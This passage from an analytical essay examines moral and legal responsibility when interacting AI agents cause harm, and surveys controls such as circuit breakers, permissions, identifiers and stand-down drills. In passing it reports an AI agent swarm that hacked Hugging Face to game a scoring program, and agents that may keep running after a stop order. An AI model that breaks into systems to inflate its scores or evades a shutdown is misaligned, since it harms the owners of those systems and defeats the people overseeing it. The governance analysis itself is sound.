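Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is not just a way to find someone to blame after an accident, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A company therefore can't satisfy the tracing condition just by writing somebody's name on a form. An overseer who doesn't understand the system fails the condition, whatever her job title. She also fails the third of the four properties if her responsibility exceeds her ability and authority.

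The phrase "in a position to understand" is the weak point. The manufacturer of the Tupolev's TCAS had published its guide in Russian as well as English, so in one sense the pilots were in a position to learn that they should follow the TCAS. Van den Hoven has argued that a pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether his working environment will let him do what he ought to. But designers and producers must make this check reasonably easy, and if a pilot fails through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to them. It seems unreasonable to expect every captain to discover that two official documents disagree and work out which is right, when the people who wrote and approved them had more time.

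In the Überlingen accident, knowledge and powers were spread among many people. TCAS's designers understood how the units coordinated, the crews heard the instructions, the controller was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and his managers tolerated his working alone. The Swiss air traffic company later accepted criticism of its training and safety management. The Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004), a government statement, accepts that people in Switzerland had made errors and reports an apology to Russia. But the tracing condition requires someone who understood enough before the accident, and it is hard to name anyone who understood both the machines and the conflicting rules around them. Knowledge of the agents' message board was similarly scattered at OpenAI.

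For interacting machines, the tracing condition should therefore require somebody who understands how the machines behave *together*. An inspector could ask a named overseer what the other machines will do if the one she oversees does something unexpected, and what she has the authority to do about it. The controller in Zurich could not have answered the first question that night, because nothing on the ground showed him the TCAS instruction to the Boeing's crew.

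## Who is responsible when no single person or machine produced the outcome?

If nobody understood how a group of machines would behave together, the tracing condition is not met. But the people harmed still want an explanation, compensation, or someone to blame. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm. The term comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, *The responsibility gap*, which is about single machines that learn.

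### Matthias's argument

If someone burns down her house while using a candle properly, Matthias holds her responsible, but if the candle explodes, he holds the manufacturer responsible. A device's instructions tell its user what it will do, and so pass control of it from the maker to her. (For candles, most of the instructions are unwritten.) When the device does something else, she no longer has that control. His argument about learning machines goes roughly like this:

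1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it.
3. So neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict what it will do in a given case, and neither has enough control.
4. So neither is justly responsible, and nobody else is either.

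In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

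The third step is the weakest. Matthias says that a machine which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. The manufacturer can therefore predict that the lift will strand somebody, even if it can't predict whom, and it could program the lift to answer every call within five minutes. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a different point.

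The argument is stronger when machines interact, because it no longer depends on the machines learning. The two programs that priced the book about flies followed fixed rules, yet neither seller could have predicted the price from their own rule alone. A limit like the one on the lift also helps less, because each owner can limit only their own machine.

### Three careful firms

Suppose a clinic orders vaccine worth £30,000, which travels in a box that stays cold for 48 hours. The journey normally takes four hours. Three firms handle the box, and each leaves the scheduling to an AI agent. The wholesaler's agent packs the box, then holds it for 20 hours to send several orders together. The courier's agent picks a cheaper route that takes 20 hours longer. The local depot's agent waits 20 hours for a fuller van.

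One 20-hour delay makes the journey 24 hours long, and two make it 44. The vaccine survives either journey but spoils if all three delays occur, because the journey then takes 64 hours. Each firm had checked that a 20-hour delay was safe and had forbidden its agent to wait any longer. Under Matthias's first premise, none of the firms is responsible, because none knew about the other delays.

Each delay was at least clearly a cause, since the box would have arrived in time without it. Even this becomes doubtful if a fourth firm adds another 20 hours. The journey then takes 84 hours, and it would have taken 64 if any one firm had been prompt. Preventing any single delay would therefore not have saved the vaccine, although together the delays plainly ruined it.

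### Responsibility without fault

Floridi uses the term "distributed morality" for large-scale moral actions that result from many local interactions among agents, not all of them human. In a 2013 paper, he argues that an ethics limited to individual agents can't deal with such actions properly.

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes a rule for cases where actions that are morally neutral on their own add up to something good or evil. By default, every node in the network that helped cause the result is fully responsible for it, whatever it intended, and can escape responsibility only by showing an excuse. A node may be a person, a program or a mixture of the two, such as a team working through a software platform.

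The rule borrows from strict liability, under which people must pay for certain harms even if they took reasonable care. It also borrows from how engineers train neural networks, by passing an error in the output backwards to adjust the connections that contributed to it. Everyone in the network should know the rule, and know that the others know it, so that they have a reason to improve the network before anything goes wrong.

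All three firms are then responsible for the spoiled vaccine. But suppose the courier's agent had asked when the wholesaler packed the box, and the wholesaler's agent had wrongly answered "an hour ago". The courier would then seem to have a good excuse, leaving only the wholesaler and the depot responsible. The rule concerns moral responsibility, so it doesn't determine how much each firm pays. A court might let the clinic collect the whole £30,000 from any responsible firm, which could then recover the others' shares. Each would ultimately pay £10,000, or £15,000 if the courier is excused.

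### Is the rule fair, and does it work?

Making the firms pay seems fairer than blaming them, because they saved money through the delays, the clinic only placed an order, and somebody has to bear the loss. But all three firms have the most natural excuse, "I couldn't have known." If Floridi accepts it, none of them is responsible and the responsibility gap returns. If he rejects it, they are responsible for something they couldn't realistically have foreseen. That may be tolerable for a company that can buy insurance, but it would be harsh on the depot's night manager, who also helped to cause the loss. The rule also needs some limit on who counts as a node, since the clinic's own order was one of the causes.

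The effect on incentives depends on how the cost is divided. Suppose such a loss occurs once a year, and any one firm could prevent it by spending £6,000 a year to make its agent check the packing time. If no firm has to compensate the clinic, none has a financial reason to pay for the check. If the three firms must pay £10,000 each, any one of them would save money by paying for the check, though each would rather another firm did.

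With ten firms in the network, each pays only £3,000 of the loss, so no firm gains by buying the £6,000 check alone. If each were fined £30,000, all ten would have a strong incentive to buy it, but they might then spend £60,000 to prevent a £30,000 loss. They would do best to share the cost of one check, at £600 each. Floridi's demand that everyone know the rule helps, because it gives the firms a reason to talk beforehand. This works better for firms that do business every week than for agents that meet once, for a few seconds.

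The rule also requires somebody to identify the nodes. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes agents that choose other companies' agents during a task, so that no human picked the combination. The company that started the task may not know which agents worked on it. If nobody can identify the depot, the wholesaler and courier pay £15,000 each and the depot pays nothing, so a firm benefits from being hard to identify.

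Some machines may have no identifiable owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to treat AI systems as medieval English law treated animals. Owned systems are like dogs, whose owners are responsible for them whatever the breed. Unowned systems that pose little risk are like foxes, which people mostly tolerated, and dangerous ones are like wolves, which people set out to eliminate. Eliminating a dangerous system prevents further harm but does not compensate anyone it has already harmed. A compulsory insurance fund could provide that compensation. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a panel in Washington discussed a fund modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

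### When the group is the agent

The philosopher Christian List has a different answer. He thinks that some groups are agents in their own right, so the group itself can be responsible when no member is. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview published on 21 October, he gives three conditions for being an agent:

- it represents its environment;
- it has goals;
- it can act on its environment in pursuit of them.

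A company or the Catholic Church can be an agent because it is suitably organised, whereas a crowd flowing through a square is not an agent, even though it may show patterns that nobody planned. List says that companies also produce responsibility gaps, since a company can do harm for which no employee, manager or board member can be held responsible. The law deals with this by holding the company itself liable.

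Franklin asked List whether this year's swarms of AI agents show early signs of group agency or are still collections of individuals. List called the developments scary for society and fascinating to study, then described a separate phenomenon, in which pooling many answers improves them. In a study from the 1990s, a political scientist graded the exams of an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class. The imaginary student did far better than the average real student. But a set of popular answers has no goals, so a swarm that outperforms its members isn't necessarily an agent.

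The swarm that attacked Hugging Face comes fairly close to meeting List's three conditions. Its message board held a shared picture of the scoring program, and its members acted together on what they read there. It is less clear whether the swarm had goals of its own. Each agent was trying to get a good score on its own task, but some ran experiments that ruined their own chances in order to help the others. The three agents that delayed the vaccine are much more like the crowd, because they had no common goal and no shared picture of the journey.

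This weakens the hope that group agency will close the responsibility gap. OpenAI ran all the agents in the swarm, so there was already a wealthy company to hold responsible. The vaccine loss had no such company behind it, but it had no group agent either. Group agency would help most with a swarm whose members have different owners and a common goal. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents with different owners to deal with one another routinely, though much of that will be bargaining, in which their goals conflict.

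A responsible group also needs something to lose, such as the assets a court can take from a company. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari asks what anyone could do to an entity with no money and no body to lock up. He was responding to a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about legal entities of this kind, which it calls A-corps. It predicts that incentives and selection will turn them into lasting organisations that have coherent goals and respond rationally to the threat of liability.

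Whether liability deters an A-corp depends on how much it owns. If an A-corp has £5,000 and takes a one-in-ten risk of causing a £30,000 loss, the average loss is £3,000. But the A-corp can lose only its £5,000, so the risk costs it £500 on average, and a profit of £600 would make the risk worth taking. Its human backers might like this arrangement, which is close to what Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* calls "responsibility laundering". A legal article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) says that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person.

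Besides appealing to group agency, List suggested in a 2021 article that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, an arrangement transfers liability to someone else, or both. The second option is more practical. For example, the three firms could agree in advance that the wholesaler will pay for any spoiled vaccine.

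### Giving people duties

Others think that the gap is mostly an illusion. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose white paper Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes, point out that courts have never looked inside a defendant's mind to find intent. They infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Courts could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people and firms that developed, deployed, integrated or used it. In deciding whether to treat the conduct as intentional, a court would consider:

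- how far the agent went beyond its instructions;
- how persistently it pursued its goal;
- whether its designers meant people to trust it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- where it was operating.

This is a good reply to Matthias's lift, and to an agent that hacks a server for its owner's benefit. It helps less with the clinic, because attributing each agent's delay to its firm leaves three firms that each did something harmless. AB 316, a Californian law in force since January 2026, has the same limitation. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which of three companies loses this defence. Its wording seems to cover all three, but that hardly matters here, because each can truthfully say that it took reasonable care and so doesn't need the defence.

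Legislators can create the missing duty, for example by requiring every firm that forwards a cold box to pass on the packing time and check the time it receives. If vaccine spoiled in this way again, at least one firm would have broken the rule. Even without a new law, the three firms now know that their delays can add up, so a firm that changes nothing is no longer being careful. The gap is therefore a serious problem mainly the first time a particular combination does harm. This is less reassuring if interacting machines often produce new combinations.

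Gabriel Weil, a law professor, prefers a rule that does not require proof of a broken duty. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, he compares developers of the most advanced AI to keepers of wild animals, who in many places must pay for the damage their animals cause, however careful they were. Hugging Face would then not have to prove what reasonable care with such a model consists of, when OpenAI holds most of the evidence. But a tiger is obviously dangerous before it escapes. The vaccine agents were not obviously dangerous, so a rule for dangerous animals would probably not cover them.

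### Existing law and contracts

The United States had no federal law specifically on liability for AI agents in early November 2026, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. General laws still apply. An influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument, and under a law that nearly every state has adopted, a program can commit its user to a contract that no human has read. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website's chatbot had told a customer, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself.

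Dickinson Wright concludes that whoever uses the tool is responsible for what it does. That seems right for promises but too simple for accidents. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully. Weil explains that this rule doesn't extend to AI agents, because they are neither employees nor persons with legal duties. Hugging Face would instead have to show that OpenAI or its staff were careless. The federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is also a poor fit, since it covers people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission.

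Courts may soon clarify some questions of responsibility. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some American courts have let product-liability claims against AI companies go ahead, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, as SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk* notes.

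Contracts also push risk towards customers. Dickinson Wright quotes new terms from a major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the courier had accepted such terms, it would be unlikely to recover its £10,000 from the company that built its agent, even if that company could have added the check most cheaply. Tesla's terms for its battery programme shift costs in a similar way.

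Such terms normally bind only the parties who agreed to them, so they would not stop the clinic from suing the agent's developer. The clinic would still have to prove its case. It also has its own contract with the wholesaler, which may have promised usable vaccine. A patient who falls ill because the clinic had none left has no contract with any of the three firms.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

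On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to make companies answer for hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives its main provisions:

- Operators would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
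- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The federal attorney general and those of the states could sue to stop either from committing or attempting such offences.

It is unclear whether the first provision requires the agent or its user to be reckless. In this summary it is the agent, but in the newspaper article that MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes, Hawley wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". The difference matters to a careful operator whose agent acts recklessly. Speakers on the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law.

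The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. A Senate hearing that Hawley chaired the day before the announcement had closed without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models. (Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discusses, is a separate bill. So is the AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, which would classify AI systems as products.)

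If it passes, the bill would make a case like Hugging Face's easier to prosecute, because prosecutors could ask what the developer knew about its agents' abilities and what safeguards it used, without having to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. But the bill addresses a lack of intent in cases where it is fairly clear whose agents did the damage. Campedelli distinguishes between machine behaviour that is criminal, merely unlawful, or only deviant, meaning that it departs from what people expect of the machine. The bill covers one kind of crime, whereas the agents that spoiled the vaccine did exactly what their owners expected, so their behaviour was not even deviant in this sense.

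## Which controls act on the interactions rather than on each machine?

The three firms that spoiled the vaccine each had a sensible time limit, but each limit covered only that firm's part of the journey. A single limit could instead cover the whole journey. The wholesaler would print the packing time on the box's label, and every firm's agent would have to send the box on if waiting would take the total past 48 hours. This rule would cover any combination of delays, including those of a fourth firm that nobody had planned for, and no firm would need to know how the others' agents work.

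Financial markets have the longest record with controls of this kind. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which automatically halt or slow trading once some measurement passes a limit, after the crash of October 1987. Exchanges and brokers now use several measures together:

| Measure | What it compares | Who triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | The price of a trade with the average over the last five minutes | The exchange's computers |
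| Trading pause | The time a share has spent at the edge of its band with a set number of seconds | The exchange's computers |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index with its last closing value | The exchanges' computers |
| Pre-trade limit | An order's size and price, and the firm's total exposure, with figures set in advance | The broker's computers, before the order leaves |
| Kill function | Often nothing, because a person decides | The trading firm, its broker or the exchange |

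For a large company's share, the band is usually 5% either side of the average. If the average is $20, nobody can trade the share below $19 or above $21. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

The average follows the price, so a band stops sudden jumps but not steady declines. A share that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never reaches the edge of the band, though it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour. The market-wide halt covers steady declines because exchanges measure the fall from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. But exchanges measure that fall in the whole index, so one collapsing share won't trigger the halt.

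Unlike all of these, the five-second pause that preceded the recovery in the Flash Crash took effect before the price could move too far. Many traders leave stop orders, which turn into ordinary orders once the price passes a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. The Chicago exchange's computers checked whether the waiting stop orders would push the price too far and, if so, paused trading.

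We can't tell from one recovery whether the pause caused it, since buyers might have returned anyway. But the mutual fund's program was still selling when the price began to rise, which suggests that buyers had mainly needed more time to appear.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading software to seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and the eighth server still had that function. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, the server kept sending orders to the market without recording that it had already filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. While trying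 to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then began to do the same thing.

Price bands are a poor defence against this, because the main error was in the quantity. A pre-trade limit would have been much better. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account that held the unwanted positions, but nobody had connected it to anything that could block an order, and the positions passed $6 billion. A kill function would also have helped. If the losses grew evenly, they were about $10 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. The staff could have stopped trading without knowing the cause, but they tried to repair the software while it was trading and made things worse.

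Knight's failure began in one firm, so it didn't result from machines interacting. But a pre-trade limit checks a machine's orders before they reach other traders, so it works whether the machine is broken or only reacting to other machines.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

Circuit breakers can also disturb markets linked to the one they stop. On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a plunge in Chinese share prices. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds.

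Such a fund holds a collection of shares, and people trade the fund like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers buy the fund when its price is below that value and sell it when its price is above. To do this they need to know what the holdings are worth, but that morning many shares had opened late or were paused. If a fifth of a fund's holdings are not trading and might reopen 10% lower, the fund's value is uncertain by 2%, which is far more than a dealer earns on a trade.

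Many dealers therefore cut back their trading, and the funds' prices fell much further than those of the shares they held. One large fund that follows the S&P 500 was at one point down about 26%, when the index was down only about 5%. Falls like this triggered trading pauses in the funds too, so dealers had even fewer prices to guide them.

Each pause followed the rules, but the rules treated each security separately, and the dealers' work depended on many securities trading at once. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause. This was sensible because a halt is only useful if trading can restart in good order.

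### Whose agent is it?

Markets have advantages that AI agents lack. A price is a single number that a computer can compare with a limit, and every order comes through a broker the exchange knows. A message between AI agents may contain no number, and its recipient may not know who sent it.

An identifier that links an agent to an accountable party solves the second problem, in which nobody can find the depot that delayed the vaccine, or a marketplace wants to block a misbehaving agent and doesn't know whom to contact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, classes identity as a "foundational" control, one that other controls depend on.

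A company may run 500 copies of one agent, each with its own task and its own record of events. An identifier for the company is enough to bill it, but people need an identifier for each copy to know which one to stop. Copies can appear and vanish within minutes, so someone has to run a register that keeps up with them. Identifying each copy also reduces users' privacy somewhat, because a record of everything a person's agent has done is close to a record of the person.

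### Permissions outside the model

An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions. A permission is outside the model if the harness or the service the agent calls enforces it. An agent without access to payments then can't make one, whatever other agents persuade its model to believe. This addresses the failure in which the agents attacking Hugging Face took their peers' behaviour as an excuse. But restricting agents also makes them less flexible. Reid and colleagues found that companies mostly keep customer-facing agents in narrow roles with strict guardrails, which leaves the agents less able to solve unusual problems.

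Permissions become harder to manage when agents create other agents, because the new agents' permissions can add up to more than the parent's own. The usual advice, which Reid and colleagues repeat, is to give a new agent some subset of its parent's permissions, but this doesn't limit the total. If an agent with a £500 budget creates five helpers that each inherit the £500 limit, every helper is within its parent's limit, but together they can spend £2,500. The parent has to divide the budget among the helpers instead of copying it.

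People can also set permissions for the channels between agents. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes treating a communication channel as a resource with its own rules, like a file or a tool, because checks on isolated actions can miss how agents coordinate. That seems right, though nobody has yet evaluated some of the paper's extended proposals. The approach also covers only channels that people recognise as such. OpenAI's agents, for example, left their messages on a software service that was there for another purpose.

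Agents can interfere with one another through shared files and databases without exchanging messages. Suppose a warehouse has ten items, and two agents both read that number. The first sells three and records that seven are left. The second sells four and, still working from ten, records that six are left, when only three are. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, report that anomalies like this appear even in simple coding tasks, because the software that coordinates agents doesn't track what each of them reads and writes.

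Database designers solved this problem long ago. One common method is to refuse the second agent's entry because the number has changed since the agent read it, and make the agent start again from seven. Mraz and colleagues want similar guarantees for agents, but they note that an agent that starts again may do something different the second time, and that the outside services it uses would need to take part in the scheme. They also note that an agent can sometimes reconcile two conflicting changes by considering what they mean, where a database would just cancel one. The method slows agents down because they have to wait or repeat work. It also wouldn't have settled the dispute between Anthropic's three agents, because their instructions conflicted even if they took turns.

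### Records that both sides sign

After the vaccine spoils, the wholesaler and the courier may dispute what one agent told the other about the packing time. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that both parties to every exchange sign a record of it. Each record contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, so if anyone alters an old record, it will no longer match the fingerprint in the next.

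The simplest option is for one trusted organisation to keep the chain, such as the company that runs the agents, as in the paper's current version. For rival firms, several operators could keep it jointly. If at most *f* of them are dishonest or broken, requiring *f* + 1 to agree on each new record ensures that at least one sound operator has agreed. Guarding against one bad operator therefore takes two signatures instead of one, and every exchange has to wait for the slower of the two. This delay would matter for an agent that deals with others many times a second.

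Records help people find out what happened and who should pay. But they can be wrong, since both agents can sign a false packing time. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that "an auditable incorrect decision remains incorrect". Records also do little good if nobody has time to read them, as METR's researchers found with their transcripts.

### Limits on rate and spending

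Dorothy Chang, a venture capital investor, set simple limits when she invited 22 people to dinner in New York and 14 of their AI agents to a parallel party in a chatroom. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* reports that she worried the agents might say something inappropriate, band together to do something nefarious, or post so much that they crashed the site. She gave them 30 minutes, banned links, and told them to share only information their humans had cleared. The time limit is the strongest of these rules because it works even if the agents all ignore the other two.

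A limit on speed gives people time to notice a problem. The two programs that priced the book about flies ran one round a day. If they had run one round a second, the price would have risen to the same peak in less than a minute.

Whoever runs a shared service needs to limit the total number of requests as well as the number from each agent, because a thousand agents limited to one request a second can still send a thousand a second together. A limit on the total would have contained the flood of job requests in Anthropic's test, but it would also have made urgent jobs wait behind trivial ones unless the operator could tell them apart. If each agent has its own allowance, an owner can also get more by starting more agents, which is another reason to link agents to owners.

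Spending limits have the same weakness. A daily limit of £100 keeps the losses from one agent's mistakes small, but if 10,000 agents run on the same model and fall for the same fraud, they can lose £1 million in a day without any of them exceeding its limit.

### Does the whole group stop?

An organisation that can stop one agent may not be able to stop a team of them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before agents get access to important systems. The organisation tells its agents to stop while they are working together, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach the systems.

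The difference between one agent and many is large. Suppose each agent obeys an order to stop 99 times out of 100. A test on one agent will probably go well. With 700 agents, about as many as took part in the attack on Hugging Face, seven will carry on, on average, and the chance that all of them stop is less than one in a thousand. (This assumes that the agents' failures are unrelated. If they influence one another, the result could be better or much worse.)

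The article's more useful point is that ordering an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. Cancelling the passwords and keys that the agents share takes a single action and works even on agents that ignore the order. A good drill would also look for processes that keep running after the agents have stopped, such as the job Flux scheduled to check indefinitely for messages from Ash, and for requests that other companies' agents are still carrying out.

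The main drawback of a realistic drill is that it interrupts real work. A company that runs the drill on a quiet Sunday with five agents will save money but learn very little about what would happen on a busy Monday.

### Coordination transparency

Jeremiah Bohr combines several of these measures in a 2026 proposal that he calls coordination transparency. He argues that current arrangements create "governance illusions", in which a screen suggests that someone is in control while the important coordination happens between machines, out of her reach. He thinks better screens won't fix this. His proposal has four components:

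- interaction logging, which records what passes between agents;
- live coordination monitoring, which looks for patterns as they form;
- intervention hooks, which are built-in points where somebody can step in;
- boundary conditions, which limit what the agents may do together.

At the German petrol stations, for example, a log could record every price change. A monitor would look for cases where one station cuts its price and a neighbour responds with a cut that makes sense only as punishment. A hook would let someone suspend automatic pricing in that town, and a boundary might cap the number of changes a day. This would be an improvement on watching each station's program separately, where nothing would look wrong.

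The monitoring has to be done by an outsider with access to all the logs, such as a competition authority, because rival stations would find it easier to collude if they could read one another's logs in real time. A person can use a hook when prices take months to rise, but in a market crash the hook has to be an automatic circuit breaker. Bohr hopes his approach will preserve democratic accountability, but whether it does will depend on who controls the hooks and who they answer to.

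### Who can act at each boundary

The framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, starts from this question of who can act. It sorts groups of agents by the least amount of common governance that any two of them share:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who can apply controls | What can newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | That organisation | Unplanned behaviour and errors that spread |
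| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared rules | Conflicting incentives and partners whose workings are hidden |
| Open | No central authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and otherwise only people acting together | Partners nobody can verify, and effects of whole populations of agents |

Problems accumulate from one tier to the next, while each organisation has less control. Anthropic could have ended the conflict between its three agents at any time. The wholesaler in the vaccine example can't switch off the courier's agent, but it can refuse to work with a courier that won't read the label. The wholesaler can only protect its own systems against an unknown agent on the internet.

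The framework also separates prevention controls from recovery controls, which limit the damage once a failure starts. It adds assurance activities, which test whether the other controls work. A spending limit is mostly prevention, a kill function is recovery, and a stand-down drill is assurance. Knight's $2 million limit would have failed the simplest assurance test, which is to send an order over the limit and see whether anything blocks it.

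Reid and colleagues describe a range of controls and leave each organisation to choose, which is reasonable given how much the stakes vary. Their account of industry in mid-2026 also suggests that many companies have time to prepare. The companies they spoke to rarely connected agents to one another by design, and many outward-facing systems had only one agent active at a time. But consumers' agents were already starting to appear as customers, and consumers can use them without approval from a risk department.

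The framework's assumption that organisations choose to enter a higher tier looks doubtful. OpenAI's agents began in what should have been a strictly singular system, but they reached the open internet without anyone at the company choosing it. A company that plans only for its intended tier could lack the controls it needs most.

### How separate should agent markets be?

If the programs that set the price of the book about flies had been trading toy money, the price would have hurt nobody. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how far markets of AI agents should be separate from the human economy. They call a set of linked digital markets where agents trade a "sandbox economy". It can arise by accident or by design, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how much events on one side can influence the other. They expect that,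 unless people change course, a vast and highly permeable one will arise by accident. They cite the Flash Crash as a warning of what might then spill over.

One proposal is to separate the agents' economy only partly from the ordinary one. A fully sealed economy would be useless, because an agent couldn't book a real hotel room in it. Agents might trade in their own currency, and people could supervise the points where it converts into ordinary money. Those points would work a little like the pause in Chicago, by letting people act more slowly than the agents.

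Separation protects people less as the agents' economy grows, because more of their money is then held in it. Suppose the agents' currency loses half its value in a minute. A company that keeps 2% of its money in that currency loses 1% of its money, which it will survive, but a company that keeps 40% there loses 20%.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that permeability is a collective property that no single actor controls. If ten exchanges limit how fast anyone can convert the currency and an eleventh doesn't, people in a hurry will use the eleventh. Even if all eleven agree to limits, holders who expect conversion to stop may rush to convert their currency first.

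They also describe a more hopeful use for the currency, in which one person pays another to give way. Suppose two people's agents want the same holiday apartment on the same dates. Getting it rather than the next best place is worth 50 credits to one person and 30 to the other. If they agree on 40 credits, the first pays 10 less than the apartment is worth to them, and the second receives 10 more than it is worth to her. She can then spend the credits on something she cares about more.

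This is a control on interactions because it replaces a race for the booking with a procedure that both users might accept. The procedure is fair only if they start with similar means, so the paper suggests giving every user the same number of credits, following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under Dworkin's "envy test", the result is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to her own.

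The paper acknowledges that a better agent may bid more cleverly with the same credits, and early studies suggest that stronger AI negotiators get better deals for their users. It also acknowledges that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to take part. I would add that if this were a market in apartments alone, the apartment's owner might question why the 40 credits went to the other guest instead of to them.

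### Ninety boats turn back

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, makes the most direct case for governing the shared environment. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back with empty holds, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. They ask how many boats will turn back at the next warning.

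They argue that training each agent to behave well is necessary but not enough. Well-behaved agents may not behave well as a group, and no real environment will contain only well-behaved agents. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time. They want to invest as much in the conditions under which agents meet as in the agents themselves.

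The harbour can deter captains from ignoring the warning without changing their motives. If ignoring it earns a captain £2,000 and the fine is £5,000, breaking the rule loses money on average once the chance of being caught is above 40%. For AI agents, identifiers would raise the chance of being caught. Where an owner is hard to find, a marketplace could take a deposit in advance and keep it if the agent breaks the rules.

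The story depends on the captains responding to rewards. This is plausible for people and for companies that choose which agents to use, but less certain for a single agent with no stake in the next trip. Still, owners will tend to keep the agents that bring back fish, so the fleet can get worse even if no individual agent does.

Bariach and Law compare the agents' situation to the state of nature in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where people distrust one another because no common power keeps them in check. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign. The comparison should worry anyone who cares who controls the harbour, because a company that owns a marketplace can write the rules to suit itself.

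### Undeclared agents

A dishonest owner won't register her agent, and an agent that uses an ordinary website can look like a person. In November 2025, Amazon sent the AI company Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer. According to the JOLT Digest, the dispute raises the question of who sets the conditions under which agents may act online. Amazon isn't neutral on this question, because it has its own shopping assistant.

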